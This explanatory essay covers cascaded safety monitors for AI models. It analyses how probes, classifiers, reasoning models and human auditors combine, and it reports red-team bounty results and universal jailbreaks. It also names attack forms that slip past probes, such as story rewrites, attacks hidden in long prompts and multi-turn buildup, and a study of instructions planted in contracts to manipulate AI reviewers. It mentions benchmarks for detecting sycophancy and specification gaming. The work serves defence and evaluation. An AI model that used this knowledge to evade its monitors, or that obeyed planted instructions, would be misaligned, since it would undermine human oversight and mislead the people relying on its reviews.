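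The probe also performs well for how little compute it uses. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it did better than a classifier a third of that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. These false alarms would mostly affect scientists, and an average over ordinary chat hides them.

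### Constitutional Classifiers++, step by step

Anthropic's first system, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. Red-teamers found two general ways around it. They could scatter a request across pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Because the loss varied so much, attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

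Cunningham and colleagues first replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the prompt. Red-teamers found it harder to beat, but it took 50% more compute to run. The team then put a smaller language model in front of it and escalated only about 10% of traffic. This setup used much less compute, but the smaller model ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of what remained. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removed nearly all of that share.

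The final version, published in January 2026, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score stays below the threshold, the reply goes out with no further check. This happens with about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads both sides of the conversation. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
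4. The system combines the two logits: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
5. If the final score is high enough, the system refuses. This happens with 0.05% of queries.

Out of a million exchanges, then, the system escalates about 55,000 and refuses about 500, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

Because of the weighting in step 4, the second classifier can't clear an exchange by itself. If the probe's logit is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the combined logit is 1.3, which still indicates harm. Stroke doctors do something similar when they treat a patient who has clear symptoms but a normal-looking CT scan. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes. But combining them can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe never escalated.

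Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows. The last column gives the counts behind the vulnerability rates.

| System | Computing cost, relative to last generation | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
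| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade (small model first) | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system (probe first) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

The lighter first stage and lower escalation rate explain most of the last drop in compute. The cascade screened all traffic with a model that needed a third of the full classifier's compute, then ran the full classifier on 10% of that traffic. This took about 43% of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the figure falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to computation if it guarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

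### How the red-teaming worked

The vulnerability counts come from a bounty programme. Participants received access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to many questions. Language models graded each answer against a checklist built from the replies of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and the top reward was $35,000.

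Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No one found a method that worked on all eight questions, whereas four methods had done so against the last-generation system, after 27 hours on average.

One finding is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Assuming findings are independent, if the probe-based production system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would yield 1.7 findings on average, and one or none about half the time. At the last-generation system's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. The results suggest that the probe-based system is at least as robust as the systems that use more compute, which is impressive because it uses an eighth of the cascade's compute. They don't establish that it is the most robust of the four.

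Anthropic changed the programme before testing the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the rewards for universal methods. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so they are unlikely to have made the newer systems look better than they were.

Bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers, however. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through, no matter how good the classifiers were.

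### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original system, using a baseline of 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073% rate for the last-generation system in the table above, the drop is about a third. In the same table, the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refuse less than the production system. The systems guarded different models at different times, so the traffic may have differed too.

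Anthropic's summary also calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper reports it as the share of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which is a very good result for ordinary users. But it doesn't establish the precision, the share of refusals that are correct. If one exchange in 10,000 were unsafe and the system caught 90% of them, 90 of the 500 refusals in every million exchanges would be correct, a precision of 18%. If only one in a million were unsafe, with the same refusal and catch rates, precision would be about 0.2%.

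Sensitivity is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on red-team attacks but reported no audit of the live exchanges that the probe cleared. The Dutch stroke cohort had a similar gap for patients whom paramedics never suspected of having a stroke.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes screen only the user's prompt, not the model's output. These requests are hard to classify because an attacker and a company's own security staff may ask nearly the same thing.

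The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as the judge. Errors are reported separately for each kind of prompt, which Cunningham and colleagues did not do. All the thresholds were set in advance on different data.

| Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's selected probe | Linear probe, average over whole prompt | Linear probe, highest moving average |
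|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% | 75.4% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| **Misses** | | | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
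| Attacks that build up over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 14.2% |

The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt. This works tolerably for short requests, but the probe misses 99% of attacks that place a harmful line among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, because the average dilutes that line's score. Using the highest value of a moving average avoids this dilution but raises many more false alarms, since a long text offers many chances for a stray peak. The selected probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, and it makes few errors of either kind on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter material because training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much.

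The selected probe's sensitivity ranges from about 58% to 98%, depending on the kind of attack. Story-like attacks got past it twice as often as they got past Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is evidence against Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's activations.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, with a different escalation rule from Anthropic's. Their system uses two thresholds, clearing prompts that the probe scores below the lower one and treating those above the upper one as attacks. Only the uncertain prompts in between go to a language model. This avoids running the language model on obvious cases, but confident mistakes by the probe get no second look.

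The cascade escalated about 8% of prompts and had a lower overall error than either the probe or the language model alone. A cascade that escalated fewer prompts could still beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at around a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

"Overall error" here depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. The researchers gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to disturb ordinary users. Because the weights apply to rates and not to individual cases, a single miss can still count as worse than a single false alarm, as it does in stroke care. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a miss would count as about 100 times as bad. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes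 in the public versions of Gemini.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI uses a topic filter followed by a reasoning model. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the first tier of the biology version as a fast classifier that decides whether content relates to biology. By GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI was using the same design for cybersecurity.

The second tier is a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It determines which category in a written list of threats a reply fits, if any, and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk. The reasoner distinguishes a biology lesson from help with a weapon, so the topic filter doesn't have to. Anthropic's probe is trained to detect harm itself, which is harder, but as a result the system escalates only 5.5% of traffic. OpenAI doesn't say what share of traffic its topic filter escalates.

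The two designs have since moved closer together. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, and the topic tier for GPT-6 Astra uses them alongside an updated version of the older text classifier. A positive result from any of these classifiers escalates the conversation. Like the Dutch rule that let paramedics act on either the scale or their own judgement, this raises sensitivity and sends more cases to the second stage.

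Published accuracy figures mostly describe the tiers together. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports the performance of the whole hierarchy but gives no separate sensitivity for the topic filter or the reasoner. It says only that the reasoner performed comparably to the one for GPT-5.5. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filter or the reasoner missed an unsafe output, and so whether the system needs a more sensitive filter or a better reasoner.

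Some combined figures are available:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 safeguards, on key prompts from red-teamers attempting tasks related to novel biological threats | 93.5% sensitivity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, biology test by SecureBio | Refused 66.2% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 99% of harmless ones |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, same test | Refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3% |

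OpenAI calls the 93.5% an early result, and it comes from work to prepare for threats beyond those its current safeguards mainly address. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, counted the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's blocks, so its results don't show the monitor's performance alone either. They do show the usual trade-off, since sensitivity rose by 17 points between the two models while the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to almost 5%. The likelihood ratio of a refusal fell from about 66 to about 18.

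Red-teaming of OpenAI's safeguards has had mixed results. In tests on GPT-5.5, experts got the model itself to give dangerous biological help, but the safety reasoner identified the most serious jailbreaks. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. For GPT-6 Astra, four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, while OpenAI's own automated searches found several new ones, and the company added mitigations for them. These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 30 hours, because the questions, the attackers and their level of access differed.

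### When the second stage is another model

In all three companies' cascades, the second stage is another AI model, and people are involved only later, if at all. OpenAI, for example, may send an account to manual review after it crosses a risk threshold, but that review judges the user's pattern of behaviour rather than rechecking each escalated output. The results above therefore cover only the automated part of a machine-then-human design. They don't measure how accurately a trained person would judge the escalated cases, or how many that person could review.

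The results of these screens also depend heavily on which model does the checking. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 language models to pick out misbehaviour in the same 3,010 examples. Half of the examples contained misbehaviour, and each of these was paired with an acceptable response to the same task. The misbehaviour included harmful answers, insecure code, sycophancy (giving in to a cue towards a wrong answer) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it).

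Miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models that missed least, but they raised somewhat more false alarms. Two Llama models flagged a large share of the acceptable responses. Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so part of the variation comes from how strict each model was. Some models did worse than others on both measures, so the rest reflects differences in ability. The models were fairly cheap, most costing under $10 per million output tokens, and newer ones may do better. But cheap models are the most likely choice for a check that has to run on millions of exchanges.

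The models' performance also depended on the type of misbehaviour. They caught open safety violations most easily. When they had to quote evidence for a positive verdict, they missed even fewer of these violations but raised far more false alarms. With sycophancy, they raised few false alarms but missed many cases, possibly because the evidence is spread through the whole response.

Extra training helped only with the kind of misbehaviour it covered. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of unsafe code, and its miss rate on that category fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. The same fine-tuned model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy questions produced low miss rates in almost every category, but false-alarm rates of 64% to 93%. After training on all 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of an unfamiliar form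 of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training.

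## How errors and workload combine when two tests run in series

A system that flags an output only when both stages are positive raises fewer false alarms than either stage alone, but misses more unsafe outputs. The size of both changes depends on how accurate each stage is and whether the two stages tend to make the same mistakes.

The design is older than language models. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector built as a cascade, a chain of classifiers in which each is more complex than the last. Nearly every patch of a photograph contains no face, so the detector could discard most patches after a few quick calculations.

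### The multiplication rule

Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of unsafe outputs, and the second stage flags 90% of the unsafe outputs it receives. The system then flags 90% of 95%, or 85.5%. Safe outputs work the same way. If the first stage wrongly escalates 5% of them and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the system wrongly flags 0.05%. In general:

overall sensitivity = first-stage sensitivity × second-stage sensitivity

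overall false-positive rate = first-stage false-positive rate × second-stage false-positive rate

Dividing the first line by the second shows that the likelihood ratios multiply too. Here they are 19 and 90, so the combined ratio is 1,710.

The rule is exact if the second stage's rates are measured on the cases it receives. More often they come from a separate test on a general mix of cases. The rule then holds only if the stages are conditionally independent, meaning that among outputs with the same true status, a positive result from one stage does not change the chance of a positive result from the other. Medical researchers commonly assume this. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they assume it partly because it simplifies the mathematics and partly because manufacturers rarely report how the results of different tests depend on one another.

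The sensitivity of two tests in series is the first test's sensitivity multiplied by the second's sensitivity on the cases it receives, so adding a second stage lowers sensitivity unless it catches every true case it receives. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that a first test with poor sensitivity spoils the whole sequence even if the second is excellent. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) measured this effect in a three-step classifier and found that 19.6% of its final errors occurred at the first step, so improving the later steps could not correct them.

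Two mediocre stages can lose almost everything. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, screened requests that combine a picture with a question. They tried a probe, a slower check that ran the model again with a written safety policy, and a cascade that required both to be positive. These are the results for SmolVLM2, a small open model:

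| Test set | Probe alone | Policy check alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench, sensitivity | 34.9% | 10.1% | 4.2% |
| VSCBench, false-positive rate | 2.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| MSSBench, sensitivity | 40.3% | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| MSSBench, false-positive rate | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The cascade raised no false alarms on either set, but on VSCBench it let through about 96% of the unsafe requests. The slower check was less sensitive than the probe, so it mostly threw away correct detections.

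### The stroke scale applied to AI traffic

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of one million outputs are unsafe. A classifier screens them all with the accuracy that Dekker and colleagues found for the CPSS stroke scale, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 34%.

The classifier would catch 80 of the unsafe outputs. It would also raise a false alarm on 66% of the 999,900 safe ones, or about 660,000. Only one positive result in 8,250 would be correct. The same error rates give a precision of 72% in the ambulance because two thirds of the patients there have had a stroke.

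Even with a good second stage, this design would perform poorly. If the second stage caught 90% of the unsafe outputs it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, it would flag 72 unsafe outputs and about 6,600 safe ones, a precision of 1.1%. It would also have to examine two thirds of all traffic. A first stage for AI outputs therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate than a stroke scale does, even though both are only triage tests.

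### A usable cascade

A more practical system uses the rates that introduced the multiplication rule. The first stage has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table compares the cascade with each stage run alone on the same million outputs, assuming the stages' errors are independent.

| System | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
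|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Second stage alone, on everything | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both in series | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% |

The first stage escalates about 50,000 outputs, and the second flags about 585 of them. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade misses four or five more unsafe outputs but removes 95% of the false alarms. The first stage therefore improves precision as well as saving money on the expensive second model.

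Each stage improves precision by multiplying the odds that an output is unsafe, which start at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies them by 19, to about 1 to 526, and the second multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 6. Only one escalated output in 527 is unsafe, so the second stage mostly examines harmless text, unlike a stroke team, which mostly sees patients with real strokes.

Precision depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. With 10 unsafe outputs in the million instead of 100, the same cascade would have a precision of 1.7%. With 1,000, it would have a precision of 63%. The number of false alarms would stay at about 500 in each case, so the cascade would flag about 509 outputs if 10 were unsafe, 585 if 100 were and 1,355 if 1,000 were. A developer who knows only how many outputs were flagged cannot easily tell these situations apart.

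Suppose that a person needs five minutes to audit an output. The workload depends on where the audit comes in:

| Outputs audited | Number | Hours | Unsafe outputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 100 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 50,090 | 4,174 | 95 |
| Flagged by both stages | 585 | 49 | 85.5 |

One person working 40 hours a week without holidays would need about 40 years to audit every output, about two years to audit only the escalated ones, and a little over a week to audit only the flagged ones. Auditing every escalated output would find 9.5 more unsafe ones than auditing only the flagged ones, and each would take about 430 extra hours to find. These figures leave out the auditor's own errors.

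### When both stages make the same mistakes

Real tests are rarely independent. Some harmless outputs, such as a security team's notes on an attack or a thriller in which a character mixes a poison, look dangerous to almost any classifier. If both stages react to the same surface features, the second will confirm many of the false alarms it is meant to remove.

The multiplication rule needs an extra term for this. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a veterinary study of an infection in sheep, gives the usual form:

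overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance among true positives

overall false-positive rate = FP₁ × FP₂ + covariance among true negatives

Se and FP are the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each test, measured separately on all cases. The covariance is how much more often both tests are positive than they would be by chance. A positive covariance raises both the combined sensitivity and the combined false-positive rate. Sensitivity rises because the two stages tend to miss the same unsafe outputs, so the second stage misses fewer of those the first one caught.

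But dependence between the stages does much more harm than good. In the worked cascade, it could raise overall sensitivity from 85.5% to at most 90%, while a correlation of 0.2 between the two stages' false alarms would raise the number of joint false alarms from 500 to about 4,800. Joint false alarms are extremely rare under independence, so even a modest overlap adds many times the original number.

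In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) use a mixing parameter, ρ, for the share of the first stage's mistakes on which the second stage repeats the first stage's verdict instead of judging independently. As ρ rises, the second stage's likelihood ratio falls, reaching 1 at ρ = 1, where the second stage adds no information.

They give this relationship in words. A simple formula with the same behaviour applies the copying to every escalated case:

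second-stage likelihood ratio = (ρ + (1 − ρ) × Se₂) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) × FP₂)

The first stage has called every escalated case positive, so copying it always produces another positive. For the worked cascade, the formula gives:

| Share copied (ρ) | Second-stage likelihood ratio | Unsafe outputs flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% | 49 |
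| 1% | 45 | 85.6 | 995 | 7.9% | 90 |
| 5% | 15 | 86.0 | 2,975 | 2.8% | 255 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 87.4 | 10,399 | 0.8% | 874 |
| 100% | 1 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 4,174 |

If the second stage copies the first stage's verdict in 1% of cases (ρ = 1%), false alarms double, because the second stage's own false-positive rate is only 1%. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/ρ, however accurate the second stage is when it judges independently. At ρ = 5%, making those independent judgments perfect would raise the ratio only from 15 to 20. Past a certain point, reducing the overlap between the two stages' errors helps more than making the second stage more accurate.

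### How alike the errors of AI judges are

Models from different companies may still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and checked their answers against trusted labels. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test set. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

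Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models from Google did (0.42 against 0.40). But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models with the same developer or base architecture, so it is unclear whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. In both papers, more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. This is a problem for a cascade, because improving both stages may also make their errors more similar.

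The result was more encouraging for pairs of unequal ability, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and small open-weight ones in the general test. Since a cascade usually puts a small model in front of a large one, it might get much of this independence by default. However, these correlations come from choices between two responses, where mistakes are common, so they can't simply go into the formulas for a screen that wrongly flags 1% of safe text.

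Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report less encouraging results for unequal pairs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested Jev, a cheap classifier-like model that returns probabilities without written reasoning, alongside ordinary language models that graded the same work against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

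Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated cascades that kept the cheap model's confident verdicts and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. This resembles Google's two-threshold cascade for Gemini. On most test sets, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half its cost. But with comparably cheap language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds.

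Some of those "errors" may have been disputed cases. Where several people had rated the work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The study was also about grading, not safety. It is still good evidence against assuming that a differently built judge will make different mistakes.

### Giving the second stage different evidence

Medical researchers judge whether two tests are independent by what each one measures. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes the independence assumption as reasonable only for tests based on "different biology", such as a visual examination of diseased tissue and a test for the microbe's genetic material. Stroke care comes fairly close to meeting this condition. An inner-ear disorder may look like a stroke in the ambulance, but it doesn't cause an arterial clot that would show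 up on the scan.

Two language models that read the same output work from the same evidence. The second stage could instead examine something the first had no access to, such as the rest of the conversation or the result of running code in isolation. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ partly does this by pairing a probe with a text classifier, but both still depend on the same exchange and may have been trained on similar examples.

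Developers can also avoid assuming independence by measuring the second stage's error rate on escalated cases. Trained people can label a random sample of the outputs that the first stage escalated, and the share of the safe ones that the second stage wrongly flags is the rate to use in the multiplication rule. A test on ordinary traffic can give a much lower rate, because most of that traffic is easy cases that never reach the second stage.

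### A measured cascade: screening contracts

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested a cascade of two models from the same company. Law firms and businesses use AI to review contracts written by the other side, which could plant text to manipulate the review. For example, a clause might tell any AI system to record that the contract contains no service-level commitments. The researchers planted such clauses in real contracts and tried to detect them.

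Of the eleven specialised classifiers tried first, several flagged most of the clean contracts, while others missed nearly all the attacks. Part of the difficulty is that these systems split a contract into chunks and flag the whole document if any chunk is positive. The median contract had 13 chunks. With a false-positive rate of 1% per chunk and independent errors, 12% of clean contracts of that length would trigger a false alarm.

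The researchers therefore used Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap general-purpose model, as the first stage, and sent only its positives to the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. They also planted a harmless instruction for any AI reviewer to include the contract's effective date in its summary. A good detector should not flag this instruction. The table shows the results on their own collection of contracts.

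| | Haiku alone | Opus alone | Haiku, then Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean contracts flagged | 1.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted attacks caught | 90.0% | At least 90.0% (inferred) | 90.0% |
| Harmless instruction flagged | 80.0% | Not flagged | 0% |
| Cost per contract | 0.02 cents less than the cascade | 6.5 times the cascade | – |

The cascade was as sensitive as Haiku alone, so Opus must have confirmed every attack that Haiku caught. The sensitivity of Opus alone therefore can't be below 90%. On a public collection of contracts, Haiku's false-positive rate was 5% and Opus's was again zero.

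Heimann and colleagues also tried using Haiku alone and accepting only verdicts with at least 95% confidence. This cost 0.02 cents less per contract than the cascade, but it caught fewer attacks (84.4%). It also still flagged the harmless instruction 65% of the time, because raising the threshold could not remove an error that Haiku made with high confidence.

This dependence is favourable because the two models agreed on the attacks but disagreed on the harmless instruction, even though they came from the same developer and read the same text. Haiku seems to have treated almost any instruction to a machine as manipulation, whereas Opus could identify the instruction's purpose. The second check helped because Opus did not share Haiku's particular weakness.

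The cascade did less well against claims that the other side's lawyers had already approved a term or excluded it from review. Opus was stricter than Haiku about what counted as manipulation and detected fewer of these claims. The cascade flags a claim only when both models flag it, so it also missed the claims that Opus missed.

The zeros are also uncertain. Haiku's false-positive rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60, which is the number the attack tests used from each collection. If the zeros also come from 60 contracts, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The researchers planted the attacks, the costs are list prices, and nobody measured how long the cascade took.

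### When a first stage saves money

If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per case, and the first escalates a share e of all cases, the average cost is c₁ + e × c₂. Running the second stage on everything costs c₂. The first stage therefore saves money only if:

1 − e > c₁ / c₂

The left side is the share of cases that the first stage clears. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, derive the same condition for systems that try a cheap model before an expensive one. If the first stage costs a tenth as much as the second, it has to clear more than a tenth of the cases to save money.

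The usable cascade clears 95% of outputs at its first stage, so that stage would save money if it cost less than 95% as much as the second. Probes meet this condition even more easily. On a larger model, Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues timed the probe at 0.23 milliseconds and the full policy check at 95.8 milliseconds, so the probe would save time if it settled more than about 0.24% of requests without the full check.

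Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a worthwhile saving. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse design, which accepted the probe's positive results and sent everything else to the slower check. Because most requests were negative, 90% to 93% still went to the slower check, and on one test set the average time fell only from 95.8 to 87.2 milliseconds.

The formula also assumes that escalated cases cost the same to process as the rest. If the escalated 5% of outputs are ten times as long as the average, they contain half of all the text, and the cascade can save at most half the second stage's cost instead of 95%. Elbakoury and colleagues give a more extreme example from ordinary model routing. The expensive model receives only 2% of requests, but each has 100 times as many tokens as the others, which reduces an apparent 17-fold saving to less than 1.5-fold.

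With three stages, such as a probe, a language model and a person, comparing only neighbouring stages can give the wrong answer about whether a stage is worth keeping. Suppose the stages take 1, 2 and 100 units of work per case. The first clears 10% of cases, the second clears another 80%, and the person examines the last 10%. The average workload is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8 units per case. If the second stage would have escalated the cases that the first clears, removing the first stage raises the average to 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 units, because the person examines twice as many cases. Comparing only the first two stages misses this saving in the person's time and makes the first look wasteful, since it takes half as much work per case as the second but clears only a tenth of the cases.

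## Human audit as the second stage

A brain scan gives a stroke doctor evidence the paramedic did not have. But a person who audits an escalated output usually rereads the text the classifier has already scored and applies a written policy to it. The auditor may understand the text far better than the classifier, but has no new evidence. People also disagree more often about what a policy forbids than about whether a scan shows fresh bleeding.

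### What would count as new evidence

An audit is more like imaging when the auditor uses facts from outside the text. The account's history is probably the easiest to get. A question about how a poison works is more worrying from a user who has been asking about a relative's will than from one who has spent a month drafting a detective novel.

Expert knowledge can also change the verdict. A classifier may flag a text because it looks like a recipe for a toxin, while a chemist can tell that the recipe would produce nothing. The most direct evidence comes from testing the instructions, which is possible for code but can't be done safely for weapons. A test also shows only whether the instructions work. If the policy forbids weapons advice of any quality, instructions that don't work still violate it.

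*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychiatrists normally rely on a patient's history, posture and body language, but someone rating a chatbot's reply sees only an isolated passage.

### How often raters agree

If two trained people apply the same policy to the same output and reach different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong or the policy is unclear. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people labelled 1,440 model responses as safe or unsafe and agreed on 85.8% of them. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

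kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa here was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the responses.

In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels. Most of the agreements were on "allow", so easy cases raised the overall figure. Where at least one annotator chose something else, they agreed only 68% of the time.

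That lower figure is a better guide to a second stage, which receives few easy cases. Agreement also fell on harder cases in *BabelSafe* (2026), where raters saw the relevant rule beside each item. Their verdicts matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time on responses written to fall near the policy's boundary. A language model generated the labels, so some mismatches may be the model's errors. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), kappas between pairs of annotators were 0.74 to 0.82 for whether a model had refused, but 0.49 to 0.61 for whether it had given unsafe help.

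Agreement also varies with the kind of attack. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied one written policy to responses to several types of jailbreak. Their kappa averaged 0.79 but ranged from a perfect 1.0 to 0.48 for an attack called Puzzler, where all three agreed on only 64 of 100 responses.

Mental health professionals can disagree about how to rate chatbots, and two studies found very different levels of agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated the same 90 simulated conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, although they split two to one on a quarter of the ratings. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies, and the same type of coefficient was 0.15. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

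The coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the scales differed, but the study designs may explain why the gap is so large. Bentley and colleagues used a form with 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Their raters read whole conversations, all worked for the same company, and received feedback on their consistency after every 30 conversations. The psychiatrists, whom Jafari and colleagues had chosen for their different approaches, rated single replies on five-point scales after one 90-minute calibration session.

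One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 out of 5 for boundaries, because few reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4, so their average scores would reflect neither psychiatrist's standard.

Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't remove such disagreements, because they reflect different clinical philosophies. That seems too pessimistic for output screening. A company can write into its policy whether a chatbot must say it is an AI, and an auditor who dislikes the rule can still apply it. But it is much harder to write a rule for how much danger a vague message implies.

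### How rater errors distort a screen's measured accuracy
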